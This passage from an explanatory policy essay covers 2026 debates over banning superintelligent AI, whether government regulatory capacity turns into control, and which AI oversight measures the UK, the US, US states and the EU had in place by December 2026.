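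The former British defence secretary Des Browne makes a related complaint in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Britain's AI Security Institute only does research and tests models that companies choose to submit, so it "cannot defend us". In the two-period example, both men think *s* is 1, because nobody could control a superintelligent system once it existed, and that the harm would be everyone's death. If they are right, testing a finished system would reveal the danger too late.

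People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether slowing down would help. Kokotajlo said that delaying it "gives society more time to prepare", and his co-author Thomas Larsen wants its development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Miotti's position depends on nobody learning how to control such systems in the extra years. Gan's model of pauses depended on the same unknown, how productive safety research is.

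Enforcing a ban on superintelligence also takes capacity. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Inspectors can't observe that during a training run, so a law would need a measurable sign of it and someone to measure it. Leicht's objections to triggers would then apply to the ban. Tracking chips also takes staff and records, and Barnett's list of options that may close suggests starting soon. Winter and Bullock similarly ask supporters of a ban to back capacity while campaigning for stronger measures.

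In April 2026 Winter and Bullock said that a treaty banning the most advanced AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The idea has gained support since. Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons in September, and more than 70 members of both houses signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called it the wrong approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill in the United States. Miotti thinks the British letter, which came three days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm, is a sign that governments can move quickly, but signing a letter is much quicker than negotiating a treaty with China. If Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in Common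 Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a worldwide ban would probably also be late.

Sceptics of regulation fear that regulatory capacity will grow into control. Winter and Bullock describe the fear that regulators given new tools will start to see problems that call for them. Their own plan gives some grounds for this, since it adds audits once reporting is in place. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, goes further, with a published plan that would let the American government stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models.

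Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can oversee regulators, and that gathering information is a poor way to abuse power. Britain's institute is some evidence for their view. Three years after its creation, it still can't compel a company to do anything, which is Browne's complaint. A legislature has to vote for each new power, so building a regulator's capacity doesn't automatically give it control over companies.

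### What governments had by December 2026

Some of these preparations already exist. The table separates those that help a government stay informed and act from those that limit what companies may do.

| Measure | What it does | Capacity or constraint |
|---|---|---|
| British and American testing institutes | Test models that developers agree to share | Capacity |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents | Mostly capacity |
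| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties | Mostly capacity |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Require documentation, and risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models; the Commission can fine developers and demand that they withdraw a model | Both |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Constraint, but unenforceable |

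Under these measures, only the European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model on safety grounds, and the Omnibus did not change the duties underlying that power.

The American government has preferred persuasion to regulation. When it presented the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories to agree on dates. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Companies will therefore choose their own auditors, who will start work before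 the standards are complete.

Fiefia raised that conflict of interest at a panel in Washington on 1 December, where he said Utah was considering making audits compulsory. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, pointed out that lawmakers would first have to decide what an AI audit measures. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that no panelist confidently expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

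President Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal work to keep America's lead in AI, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The force may give the government expertise it lacks, but an office meant to keep America ahead has little reason to recommend slowing down. People who fear that government capacity will become government control have more reason to watch an office run by the head of the intelligence services than one that tests models.

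Congress might add to the list or remove some of it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by two House members from different parties, would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out the industry's case for a single national standard. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

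Trahan's version would preserve more option value, because states could still respond to a danger that Congress had not foreseen. Winter and Bullock add that Congress should override state laws only after deciding what will replace them. If Congress passes nothing, California and New York will collect much of the official information about the leading American developers. Winter and Bullock say that state governments generally can't handle detailed confidential reports securely, and that a single state could do little with them.
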